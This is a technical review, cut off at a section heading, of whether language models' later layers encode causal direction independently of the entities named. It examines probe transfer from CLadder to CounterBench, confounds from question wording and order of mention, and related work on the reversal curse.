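# Do Later Layers of Language Models Represent Causal Direction Independently of the Entities Involved?

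## The hypothesis and what it would take to confirm it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and much of that text is about what causes what. Suppose a model processes one story in which smoking causes cancer and another in which a blicket causes a wug. Psychologists invented the words "blicket" and "wug" for experiments, so the model's knowledge of the world is almost no help in the second story. Do the model's internal states after each story have something in common that marks smoking and the blicket as the causes?

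Today's language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers, one after another. One hypothesis is that the later layers represent a story's causal direction (which of two events is the cause and which the effect) in the same form whichever people, things or made-up words fill the two slots. The alternative is that the model handles the smoking and cancer story using what it has learned about smoking and cancer, and that nothing in its state for that story would help anyone pick out the cause in the blicket story.

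### Layers, hidden states and the last token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that one of Meta's Llama models needs four of them for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists up through the layers. A layer has an attention part, which lets each token's list take in information from the lists of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it:

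state after layer k = state after layer k−1 + attention output of layer k + feed-forward output of layer k

The list for one token after a given layer is a hidden state, and the running sum is that token's residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Because each layer adds to the stream, whatever an early layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels or swamps it, so passing through many layers does not by itself remove information about names.

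Models have different numbers of layers, so comparing layers across models requires relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers in its model. For example, layer 24 of 28 is at a relative depth of 86%.

Attention lets a token's hidden state take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, so only the last token of the prompt has a hidden state that can draw on the entire story and the entire question. The model also computes the probabilities of its next word from that token's hidden state after the final layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. The last prompt token is therefore a natural place to look for an answer as it forms. The names in the story come earlier, and they affect the last token's hidden state only through the information that attention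 carries there.

### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on stored hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. They label each state and look for a list of weights w and a number b such that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. Here h is the hidden state, w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

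In a simplified example, a hidden state has only two numbers, one that varies with causal direction and one that varies with vocabulary. Label 1 means that the question matches the story ("Does smoking cause cancer?") and label 0 means that it reverses the causal direction ("Does cancer cause smoking?"). In the training stories, the vocabulary number happened to be slightly lower for matching questions, so the fitted probe gives it some weight too, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For a matching question with state (1.5, 0.5), the probe computes 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88. For a reversed question with state (0.2, 1.4), it computes −1.5, which gives 0.18, so it classifies both questions correctly.

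A matching question about blickets might have the state (1.4, 3.4). The causal number has hardly changed, but the vocabulary number is much higher, so the probe computes −1.1, which gives a probability of 0.25 and the wrong answer. The state still contained the information needed, since a probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −1.5 would have classified all three states correctly. A probe's transfer accuracy is the share of answers it gets right, without refitting, on a kind of text it was not trained on. High transfer accuracy is evidence that the representations of the two kinds of text share something, but low transfer accuracy may only mean that the probe gave weight to the wrong numbers.

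Researchers can also edit a hidden state h by projecting out a chosen vector w, which removes the part of h that lies along w and leaves h − (w·h / w·w) w. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) projects out a probe's weights, then trains fresh probes on the remainder to test whether the information survives elsewhere. In the toy example, projecting out w = (2, −1) turns (1.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 1.4) into (0.6, 1.2). The original probe now returns 0.38 for both.

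Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Paris" and "Rome". They then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause the change. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

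### Where the hypothesis comes from

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, May 2026) gave the hypothesis its present form, though the paper is mostly about a different finding. When a story contradicts common sense, for instance by saying that smoking prevents lung cancer, a linear probe recovers the answer that the story supports about 97% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers are right about half the time.

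In an appendix, they tested whether such a probe works outside the benchmark that supplied its training stories. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, they trained the probe on stories about real things and tested it on stories with nonsense words. Its accuracy on two test sets was 51% and 61% at layer 16, and 84% and 91% at layer 24, compared with 50% for guessing. They attributed this to the probe picking up the meanings of particular words in early and middle layers, and said that by layer 24 the representation "has factored out entity identity". They called this consistent with "the known result that deeper layers encode more abstract, entity-independent representations", but cited no source for that result.

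Other work on layer depth does not obviously supply the missing citation. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) locates the components for abstract relations mostly in the later layers, which fits the hypothesis. But *Relation Before Entity* (2026), which studies the recall of facts such as the capital of France, reports that models settle the relation at earlier layers than the entity. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a token's identity becomes less readable and then partly recovers in later layers.

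"Factored out" can also mean two things. In the strict sense, the names are gone from the hidden state. In the loose sense, one probe can read causal direction in the same way whatever the names are, even if the state still contains them. Successful transfer supports only the loose sense, because a probe can ignore information that is still present. The strict sense cannot hold everywhere in the network, because a model that has to name the cause needs a binding, which is a link between a particular entity and its role as cause or effect. If the names are gone at the last token, the model must still be able to retrieve them from earlier tokens.

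### "Direction" and "causal"

Ding and Zhang write that the state at layer 24 "retains only the abstract relational direction", a phrase in which two meanings of "direction" are easy to confuse. Causal direction is a fact about a story, such as that smoking leads to cancer and not the reverse. An activation direction is a vector in the space of hidden states, such as a probe's weights w, along which some property may vary. The hypothesis is that causal direction varies along some activation direction. The two can change independently, since a story can reverse cause and effect while the relevant vector stays the same, and two probes can use quite different vectors to detect the same causal fact.

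"Causal" also has more than one meaning. It can describe a relation in the text, as in "the story's causal claim". It can also describe the effect of an edit to the model. In this sense, a hidden state is causal for an answer if changing the state changes the answer. The Eiffel Tower experiment is causal in this sense, even though its prompts describe no causes. A third use is in "causal masking", the rule that a token cannot attend to later tokens.

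### Five claims

The hypothesis bundles together five claims:

1. Causal direction can be read from hidden states.
2. The reading carries over to new entities.
3. It carries over better at greater depth.
4. It reflects cause and effect, rather than the order of mention or the wording of the question.
5. The model uses it when it answers.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim that a property is readable from a language model has to name the model, layer, property and dataset, and that the probe's average error on that dataset has to stay below a stated tolerance. The choice of property can decide the outcome. In a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% at telling the player's own pieces from the opponent's. Similarly,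 the same text about causes can be labeled by whether the event named first is the cause or by whether the question matches the story, and a probe may do well on one label and badly on the other.

A high score also needs a control for comparison, because a probe can do well by memorising word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which assign random labels to word types and measure how well the same kind of probe learns them. Ding and Zhang did this with pairs of causes and effects. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the control probe averaged 68% and the real one scored 99%. The margin is large, but the control probe still scored above the 50% expected by chance, and 13 of the 31 pair types appeared in both the training and the test stories, so memorising words could have helped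 the real probe.

Made-up words remove that help, which is why the test on new entities matters. Entity independence is logically stronger than readability because it requires one w and one b that work for all entities, whereas readability allows a different probe for each set of entities.

Only transfer accuracy can test the claim about depth, because accuracy on familiar stories can be near its ceiling from an early layer onwards. Transfer accuracy that rises with relative depth in several models would support the claim, provided the layers are chosen before anyone looks at the test results. "Later" also needs a definition, since Lee and colleagues find that many properties are easiest to read in the middle layers and fade towards the last one.

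Transfer evidence is weakest for the fourth claim. If every story uses the same template, such as "X causes Y" with different entities filled in, the cause always comes first, and a probe that has learned only mention order will perform as well as one that has learned causal direction. It will also transfer perfectly to blickets and wugs, because mention order doesn't depend on the entities either. Ding and Zhang used paired prompts, one asking whether c causes e and the other whether e causes c, and they concede that the label is "partly confounded with question format". Ruling out these alternatives requires texts that sometimes mention the effect first, as in "cancer results from smoking", and questions whose wording gives no clue to the label.

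Even an accurate probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* why evidence of the first is not evidence of the second. A probe establishes an association between a hidden state and an answer, but some other property computed in earlier layers might produce both. Ding and Zhang define "encode" by three conditions: the probe recovers the right answer, it recovers the opposite answer when the prompt reverses cause and effect, and control probes stay at chance. These conditions test whether the information can be read from hidden states. To test whether the model uses it, Ding and Zhang edit those states.

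According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), removing a concept from a network can show whether the network uses it, but not how. Patching an entire late-layer state at the last token is also hard to interpret, because the state may already contain the finished answer, and the patch may then transfer a "yes" and no causal direction. A more telling experiment would copy only the supposed direction signal from the blicket story into a run on the smoking story, with the two stories arranged so that their causal directions differ. If the model relies on an entity-independent record of direction, its answers should then treat cancer as the cause of smoking and should not involve blickets.

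## A probe trained on real-world stories and tested on nonsense words

The transfer experiment behind the hypothesis reused hidden states that Ding and Zhang had already stored from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. They trained a linear probe on the states for 160 prompts about real things, froze its weights, and tested it on the states for 320 prompts about made-up things.

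### The two benchmarks

The real-world prompts came from CLadder, a 2023 collection of 10,112 causal questions. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A program works out the correct yes-or-no answer to a question about the graph, and a fixed sentence template turns the graph and the question into English. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) reproduces an item in which talent and hard work each affect whether an elite institution admits a student. Among admitted students, talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66, and the question is whether talent affects hard work. The correct answer is no. An admitted student with little talent probably worked hard, which is enough to produce the correlation.

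CLadder's stories come in commonsense, nonsense and anti-commonsense versions. The commonsense stories use examples from the literature on causality. The nonsense stories replace every variable with an invented word, as in "zory affects gwet". Accounts of the anti-commonsense stories differ. Vamosi writes that they replace one variable with an unrelated concept, and *CausalEval* (2024) gives an example in which a full moon affects the weather and a sprinkler, which both affect whether the ground is wet. Ding and Zhang instead describe stories whose evidence contradicts common sense.

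The made-up prompts came from a different benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues), which fills every story with invented words so that models cannot answer from what they already know. Its 1,200 questions concern networks of five to nine events. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints one in which Blaf causes Ziklo, either one is enough to cause Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Trune has occurred, and the question is whether Lumbo would occur without Ziklo. The benchmark's answer is yes, presumably because Blaf would have caused Trune anyway.

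Neither of these questions asks which event causes which, so Ding and Zhang ask their own paired questions about the stories, a forward one (does c cause e?) and a reversed one (does e cause c?). For the admissions story, the pair could be "Does talent cause admission?" and "Does admission cause talent?" The 160 CLadder prompts are 80 forward and 80 reversed questions, all about commonsense stories. The CounterBench prompts form two sets of 160, called adjacent and transitive. In the adjacent set, the story presumably links the two events directly, like Trune and Vork, while in the transitive set the link runs through other events, as from Trune to Lumbo.

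The new questions also avoid some faults in the benchmarks. Dai and colleagues found that some CLadder items leave out information needed for the answer. One asks whether jyka positively affects kwox through yupt but gives no probabilities for yupt. A forward question about the same story can be answered from its statement that jyka affects yupt.

### Accuracy at each layer

Ding and Zhang fitted a separate probe at each layer listed below. The CLadder column gives accuracy on held-out CLadder stories, and the other two columns give transfer accuracy on CounterBench.

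| Layer | Relative depth | CLadder, held-out stories | CounterBench, adjacent | CounterBench, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 14% | 98.8% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| 8 | 29% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 43% | 98.1% | 59.4% | 57.5% |
| 16 | 57% | 99.4% | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 71% | 98.1% | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| 24 | 86% | 98.1% | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| 28 | 100% | 95.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |

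At layer 0, no information has moved between tokens, so if every prompt ends with the same token, the probe receives the same numbers each time and can only guess. By layer 4, the probe classifies 98.8% of the held-out CLadder questions correctly, and its accuracy on CLadder barely changes until it drops slightly at the last layer.

Transfer accuracy, by contrast, rises a little by layer 8 and falls back at layer 16, where the probe is at chance on the adjacent set. It then rises sharply by layer 20, peaks at layer 24 and drops again at the last layer.

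By layer 8, a probe trained on CLadder's real-world stories can tell forward questions from reversed ones in CLadder, and a probe trained on CounterBench's nonsense stories can do the same in CounterBench. Ding and Zhang's CounterBench probes did best at layer 8, and at layer 24 they still scored 98.1% on the adjacent set and 98.8% on the transitive set. However, the layer 8 probe trained on CLadder gets only 65 to 70% on CounterBench. Only this transfer between datasets improves with depth, and it does not improve steadily.

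Changing the training stories made little difference. A probe that Ding and Zhang trained on both commonsense and anti-commonsense stories scored 80.0% and 91.9% on CounterBench at layer 24, about the same as the commonsense probe. Probes trained on one kind of CLadder story and tested on the other scored 96.9% and 97.5%.

In the table, the probe scored higher on the transitive set at every listed layer from 16 onwards, even though that set should be harder because a model has to chain several statements together to find the causal link. Perhaps the probe relies on something other than that link, such as which event the story mentions first, since that order may be clearer when the two names are further apart.

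### How far to trust the peak at layer 24

Ding and Zhang state that they picked layer 24 after seeing the transfer results, and that they used layer 16 elsewhere in the paper. Picking the best of several layers tends to overstate the best score. The test sets are also smaller than they look. Forward and reversed questions come in pairs about the same events, so 160 prompts may amount to only 80 independent items. For an accuracy p on 80 items, an approximate 95% interval is

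p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/80)

For the adjacent set, this gives 40 to 62% at layer 16 and 76 to 92% at layer 24. For the transitive set it gives 50 to 71% and 85 to 97%. Neither luck nor the choice of layer could plausibly produce a rise of that size. The fall after layer 24 is less certain, because the intervals at layer 28 are 63 to 82% and 77 to 93%, and both overlap with those at layer 24. (A test that compared the same prompts at both layers would be more sensitive.)

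These intervals account for the small number of prompts but not for variation between models. Ding and Zhang ran other tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but they report the transfer sweep only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table lists only every fourth layer, so the jump between layers 16 and 20 could be gradual or happen at a single layer.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) used a stricter design for a related problem, whether a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. It used 49 pairs of questions, with identical evidence for both questions in a pair. It fixed one hidden-state location in advance and counted a pair only if the probe got both questions right. Across three models, the probes got 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs right. The tasks differ too much to compare scores, but both rules would be easy to apply to CounterBench. At layer 24, the CLadder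 probe made 25 errors on the 160 adjacent prompts, so if those prompts form 80 pairs, it got both questions right in 55 to 67 of them. At layer 16 it made 79 errors, so it could have got both right in anywhere from 1 to 40 pairs.

### A probe can score 50% and still separate the classes

The range from 1 to 40 is wide because accuracy near 50% can have two different causes. The probe's activation direction may not distinguish forward from reversed questions in the new stories at all, or it may distinguish them perfectly but with every score on the same side of the probe's threshold.

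An extension of the earlier toy example, with numbers that do not come from Ding and Zhang, shows how this can happen. The probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, classifies a question as forward if the score w·h + b is above zero. In the real-world stories the vocabulary number, which comes second in each hidden state, is around 1 and the probe works well. In the nonsense stories it is around 3.5:

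| Question | Hidden state | Score | Classification | Score minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, story 1 | (1.4, 3.4) | −1.1 | reversed (wrong) | +1.2 |
| Forward, story 2 | (1.6, 3.5) | −0.8 | reversed (wrong) | +1.5 |
| Reversed, story 1 | (0.2, 3.4) | −3.5 | reversed (right) | −1.2 |
| Reversed, story 2 | (0.1, 3.6) | −3.9 | reversed (right) | −1.6 |

The unfamiliar vocabulary lowers all four scores by about the same amount, to below zero. The probe therefore classifies every question as reversed and gets half of them right. But both forward questions score higher than both reversed ones, so the probe's activation direction still separates the classes. Subtracting the average score, −2.3, from each brings accuracy to 100% without changing w.

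Another remedy is to use a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen forward question scores higher than a randomly chosen reversed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, as with the probe in the example. Since Ding and Zhang's questions come in pairs, they could also count how often the forward question scores higher than its reversed partner.

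Ding and Zhang report only accuracy at a fixed threshold. An AUROC near 1 at layer 16 would mean that the probe's activation direction already transfers in the middle of the network and that the later layers only shrink an offset between the benchmarks. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the middle-layer probe learned something that doesn't apply to CounterBench. Ding and Zhang describe the late representation as more abstract, which fits the second result much better. Their public release includes the probe's output for each item, so anyone who has those outputs for the transfer test could compute the AUROC.

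Research on other probes gives no reason to assume either answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct from incorrect medical statements. When the style changed from textbook prose to another style, such as colloquial language, the probes still ranked the statements well, but the best threshold changed. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which studied probes on video models, resetting only the threshold using eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap to the best possible threshold. That threshold had shifted because the proportion of positive cases changed, which cannot explain Ding and Zhang's result if half the questions in each set are forward. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes for unsafe combinations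 of images and text. On a new benchmark their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on that benchmark, and no threshold came close to fixing this.

The fitting of a probe can itself make it sensitive to such shifts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. They split the hidden state into uncorrelated components and showed that the probe's weight on each one is

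weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the component + λ/n)

where n is the number of training examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. If λ is zero, a component that hardly varies in the training data can receive a huge weight because of a tiny accidental covariance with the target. New text that moves that component even slightly would then shift every score. In the model Llama-2-7B, the error of an unpenalised probe for birth years rose from 0.05 on its training names to 0.38 on new names, while that of a penalised probe went only from 0.27 to 0.28. Ding and Zhang did penalise large weights, but they used a single strength throughout. The formula also doesn't apply directly to their kind of probe, which predicts a class.

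### New entities or new wording?

CounterBench differs from CLadder in more than its vocabulary. CLadder's stories give probabilities and describe causal links with phrases like "has a direct effect on", whereas CounterBench's consist of short statements that one thing causes another. The CLadder probe's failure on CounterBench at layer 16 may therefore be due to the unfamiliar entities, the unfamiliar sentences, or both.

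Ding and Zhang blame the entities, but two of their other results suggest that wording matters more.

In one test, the wording stayed the same and the stories changed. Probes that Ding and Zhang trained on commonsense CLadder stories scored 99.4% on anti-commonsense ones at both layer 8 and layer 16. Fewer than half of the types of cause-and-effect pair occurred in both sets, so the probes must have classified many unfamiliar pairs correctly, at layers where they supposedly depend on word meanings.

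In the other, the stories stayed the same and the wording changed. Ding and Zhang wrote 80 anti-commonsense items in five ways, fitted a probe to each version at layer 16, and tested every probe on every version:

| Trained on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 95.6% | 83.8% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Short | 83.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
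| Passive | 50.0% | 63.1% | 100% | 50.0% | 93.8% |
| Chinese | 55.0% | 80.6% | 56.2% | 100% | 56.9% |
| Indirect | 50.0% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 100% |

The 20 entries where the wording changed average 67.2%. This is not much better than the 50.6% and 60.6% that the CLadder probe scored on CounterBench at the same layer, even though the causes and effects in this test stayed the same, apart from being translated into Chinese. Ding and Zhang call the result fragile and conclude that the probe's activation direction depends on the template.

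A change of wording is therefore enough to cause most of the failure at layer 16, while a change among real-world entities causes almost none. Nonsense words could still be a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar real ones, because a model splits them into unusual tokens and has no meanings to attach to them. CLadder's own nonsense stories would test this well, since they combine CLadder's wording with invented entities. Ding and Zhang used these stories for other controls but do not report layer-by-layer results for transfer to them. They also did not repeat the test of five wordings at layer 24. If the average there were much higher than 67%, the later layers would have become less dependent on wording, which is a different kind of abstraction from independence of entities.

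Four of the 20 transfer entries in the table of wordings are exactly 50.0%, or 80 correct out of 160, which may be an effect of the threshold. A probe that guessed at random would get exactly 80 only about 6% of the time. A probe whose scores all fell on the same side of the threshold would get 80 every time, because each forward question has a reversed partner. The CLadder probe's 81 out of 160 on the adjacent set at layer 16 looks similar, but random guessing lands within one of 80 almost one time in five. The scores could all fall on one side because the baseline shifted, or because the probe reacts to the story and ignores the question. Comparing the scores within each pair would distinguish these two explanations.

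### Shuffled labels, base models and the question's format

To check for memorised word pairs, Ding and Zhang trained control probes on random labels, giving each pair the same label for its forward and reversed questions. The real probes beat the control probes by 0.30 to 0.36 on every model, a margin they call selectivity.

The control probes averaged 64 to 69%, and memorising word pairs would explain most of that. A probe that learned the random labels of the 13 pair types shared by the training and test stories, and guessed on the other 18, would score 71% if all types were equally common. So these probes can memorise word pairs, but the real probe can't work this way, because a forward question and its reversed partner contain the same pair of words and have opposite labels.

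For the same reason, the control can't detect a probe that picks up on the format of the question, the confound that Ding and Zhang concede. The score of 98.8% at layer 4 makes this more worrying, because the model has had few layers in which to work out the story's causal structure. For the commonsense stories, the probe might need only the question, since "Does smoking cause cancer?" is more likely to deserve a yes than "Does cancer cause smoking?" whatever the story. A simple control would be to delete the story and see whether the probe still works. *Same Evidence, Different Target* included a control of this kind, and without the evidence its probe recovered no complete pairs.

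Ding and Zhang also tested base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. On CLadder's anti-commonsense stories, probes scored 99.4% on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 100% on that of Qwen2.5-14B, so whatever the probes detect is present before assistant training. They did not run this control on CounterBench, so it doesn't show when the transfer between benchmarks arises.

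### Six kinds of story that separate causing from co-occurring

A probe that tells forward from reversed questions might still be unable to tell causes from events that merely go together. Because of this, and because of the problem with question format, Ding and Zhang rest their case on a further set of stories about two events, a and b. The set has six families with 24 items each:

- a directly affects b, and the story conveys this without causal words (correct answer: yes);
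- a third event causes both a and b (no);
- a and b occur together, with no causal link (no);
- the text uses the word "cause", but the stated evidence contradicts it (no);
- a and b occur together with certain frequencies, and information about an intervention shows that a affects b (yes);
- a and b occur together with the same frequencies, but the intervention shows that a third event is responsible (no).

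The probe was right about every item in all six families on both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the models' own yes-or-no answers were also all correct. Ding and Zhang read the hidden states at the final layer of each model, which is layer 48 in Qwen2.5-14B and layer 32 in Mistral-7B. Each model computes its next word from that state, so a linear probe should have no trouble reading the correct answers there. The probe may have picked up only the "yes" or "no" that the model was about to produce.

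With an earlier version of the stories, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B wrongly accepted "a causes b" for all 20 stories with a common cause and for 11 of the 20 with only a correlation. Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to ambiguity in the old template.

Ding and Zhang also left whole families of stories out of the training set. When they held out the common-cause, correlation-only and conflicting-word stories, the probe got all of them right. When they held out the two families with matched frequencies, it got only 2 of their 24 direct-link stories right (8.3%), although the model's own answers were still all correct. They treat the second result as a limit on how far the probe generalises.

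The two results may have the same explanation. The correct answer is always no in the three families of the first test and always yes in the matched direct-link family. A probe that answers no to any unfamiliar kind of story would therefore score 100% on the first test and 0% on the matched direct-link family, which is close to what happened. The training data for the second test may well have pushed the probe toward no, since the answer was yes in only one of the remaining families. The perfect score on the first test is therefore poor evidence that the probe had learned what a direct cause is.

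Variations in phrasing also caused errors. With several templates per family, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7% on held-out items. But when a correlation-only story gave the information about the intervention first, the probe was right only 16.7% of the time, and the model's own answer was right 37.5% of the time.

### The gap between the probe and the spoken answer

Ding and Zhang's main finding was a gap between the probe and the models' own yes-or-no answers on anti-commonsense items. The gap appeared at every model size, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

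Accuracy depends heavily on how the question is phrased and which answer options it offers. On the anti-commonsense items, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 26% when the question was "Did c cause e?" and 99% when it had to choose between an arrow from c to e and an arrow from e to c. The correct arrow was always the first option, so a habit of picking the first option would help. That habit can't be the entire explanation, because the model stayed below 40% in a different two-option format that also put the correct answer first. Qwen2.5-72B answered 69% of the plain causal questions correctly, but only 24% when the question asked about a "real" cause.

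According to the paper's main text, Ding and Zhang chose the best layer for this comparison using only commonsense items, but according to an appendix, they chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the anti-commonsense items, which are the test items. This discrepancy makes little difference to the gap, since the probes scored at least 91.9% on every model at layers 8 and 16, which Ding and Zhang had fixed beforehand. It does mean that the "best" layer doesn't show where in the network causal direction arises. For Qwen2.5-14B, one table lists layer 16 as the best and another lists layer 28, and the probe scores above 99% at both.

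The gap is still relevant to entity independence because, if a late layer represents causal direction in a form that a probe can read in any story, the model evidently doesn't always use that representation when answering yes or no. Ding and Zhang tested whether the model uses it at all by removing, swapping and replacing parts of the hidden state. Those edits provide separate evidence from the probe's transfer.

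## Whether models' causal judgements follow the relation or the order of mention

Ding and Zhang's probe may have learned only the order in which events are mentioned. If a story says that Trune causes Vork, the events appear in the same order in the forward question and in the opposite order in the reversed one. A signal that records only whether the two orders match would separate these questions perfectly for any pair of names, but it would be the same if the story said that Trune dislikes Vork.

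Three properties of a story and question determine the correct answer. Each has the value +1 or −1:

- m is +1 if the question names the events in the story's order.
- s is +1 if the story names the cause first ("Trune causes Vork") and −1 if it names the effect first ("Vork results from Trune").
- q is +1 if the question names the supposed cause first ("Does Trune cause Vork?") and −1 if it names the supposed effect first ("Does Vork result from Trune?").

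The answer is yes exactly when m × s × q = +1. Ding and Zhang always ask whether one event causes the other, so q is always +1. If every story also names the cause first, as the CounterBench story about Trune does, m alone always gives the right answer. If half of the stories named the effect first, m alone would give the right answer only half the time.

### Events known only by number

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, found that a model can rely almost completely on this shortcut. They invented 100 events and drew up a graph of which events caused which. They then finetuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text that gave only the order in which events happened. One version mentioned the earlier event first ("event5 preceded event28") and another mentioned the later event first ("event28 followed event5").

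For the test, they took pairs in which X did cause Y in the graph. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to X causing Y, to Y causing X and to no causal link. The table shows how often X causing Y came out on top:

| Order in the training text | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

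The two training sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two test sentences, so a model that followed the meaning would produce four similar numbers. The model had learned only which event numbers tend to come after which others. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the causal test statements with statements like "X is related to Y", the first row became 98.14% and 0.92%.

Ordinary text gives some support to the habit of treating the first event mentioned as the cause. For 40 well-known causal pairs in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, the cause came first in 60.77% of the passages where both events appeared close together. Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, relied on order just as much. But reversing the order of the events in about 10% of the training sentences was enough to weaken the habit.

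When the order of mention was fully randomised, the models instead inferred that the earlier event had caused the later one, which is the post hoc fallacy. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", it chose the first for 71.29% of pairs, and in the three-way comparison larger models made the inference more often. The inference was true of the test pairs, but nothing in the training text justified it. A second alternative to the hypothesis about later layers is therefore that they could represent which event happened earlier. Such a representation would also work for any names and would usually agree with causal direction.

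### The reversal curse

The model in this experiment could complete "event5 causes" with "event28" but could not complete "event28 is caused by" with "event5". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had described the same pattern for other facts in *The Reversal Curse*, reporting that training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they finetuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When the prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

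The problem also affects real people. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of models that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often can't name her son, and says that the problem occurs at every model size. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even training on the entire internet would not remove it, because most facts are rare. They propose training on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but the names intact.

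*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. The inverse of "smoking causes cancer" is "cancer is caused by smoking", whereas "cancer causes smoking" is a different, false claim. A reversed causal question is therefore not automatically a case of the reversal curse. A model under the curse fails to recognise the valid inverse, which means it does not represent the relation independently of word order.

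The reversal curse also concerns facts that a model learned in training. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, the facts are in the prompt, where the model can read both names whichever came first. So even if a model's recall of trained facts depends on the order of mention, its use of facts in the prompt may not.

### Stories told from effect to cause

The order of mention also affects how models read, at least those from 2024. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked language models to write stories that narrated chains of events either from cause to effect or backwards. In one backward story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, which resulted from an art exhibition. Human readers recovered the right causal order from 98% of a sample of 100 stories.

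The researchers then asked GPT-4o whether one event in a story caused another. It did very well on the forward stories and clearly worse on the backward ones, especially when the chains were long, and it often judged the event mentioned first to be the cause. Asking it to reason step by step barely helped. But when they asked it to write out the story's whole causal graph and took the answers directly from that graph, it did as well on backward stories as on forward ones. This improvement disappeared when they gave the model both the graph and the story and asked again.

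GPT-4o could therefore work out the direction and still answer by order of mention when the question was direct. (*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that order of mention also governs how models internally locate the facts that a text states.)

The same gap appeared when stories contradicted common knowledge. Using causal chains and sentences from real web text, Yamin and colleagues compared links the model found plausible with links it found atypical, such as one from streambank erosion to higher prices. Direct answers were right 90.9% of the time for plausible links and 52.1% for atypical ones, while answers taken from the extracted graph were right 97.9% and 93.2% of the time. This resembles Ding and Zhang's result for stories that contradict common sense, although here the better answer came from the model's own output rather than from a probe.

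### Newer models on causes stated in a text

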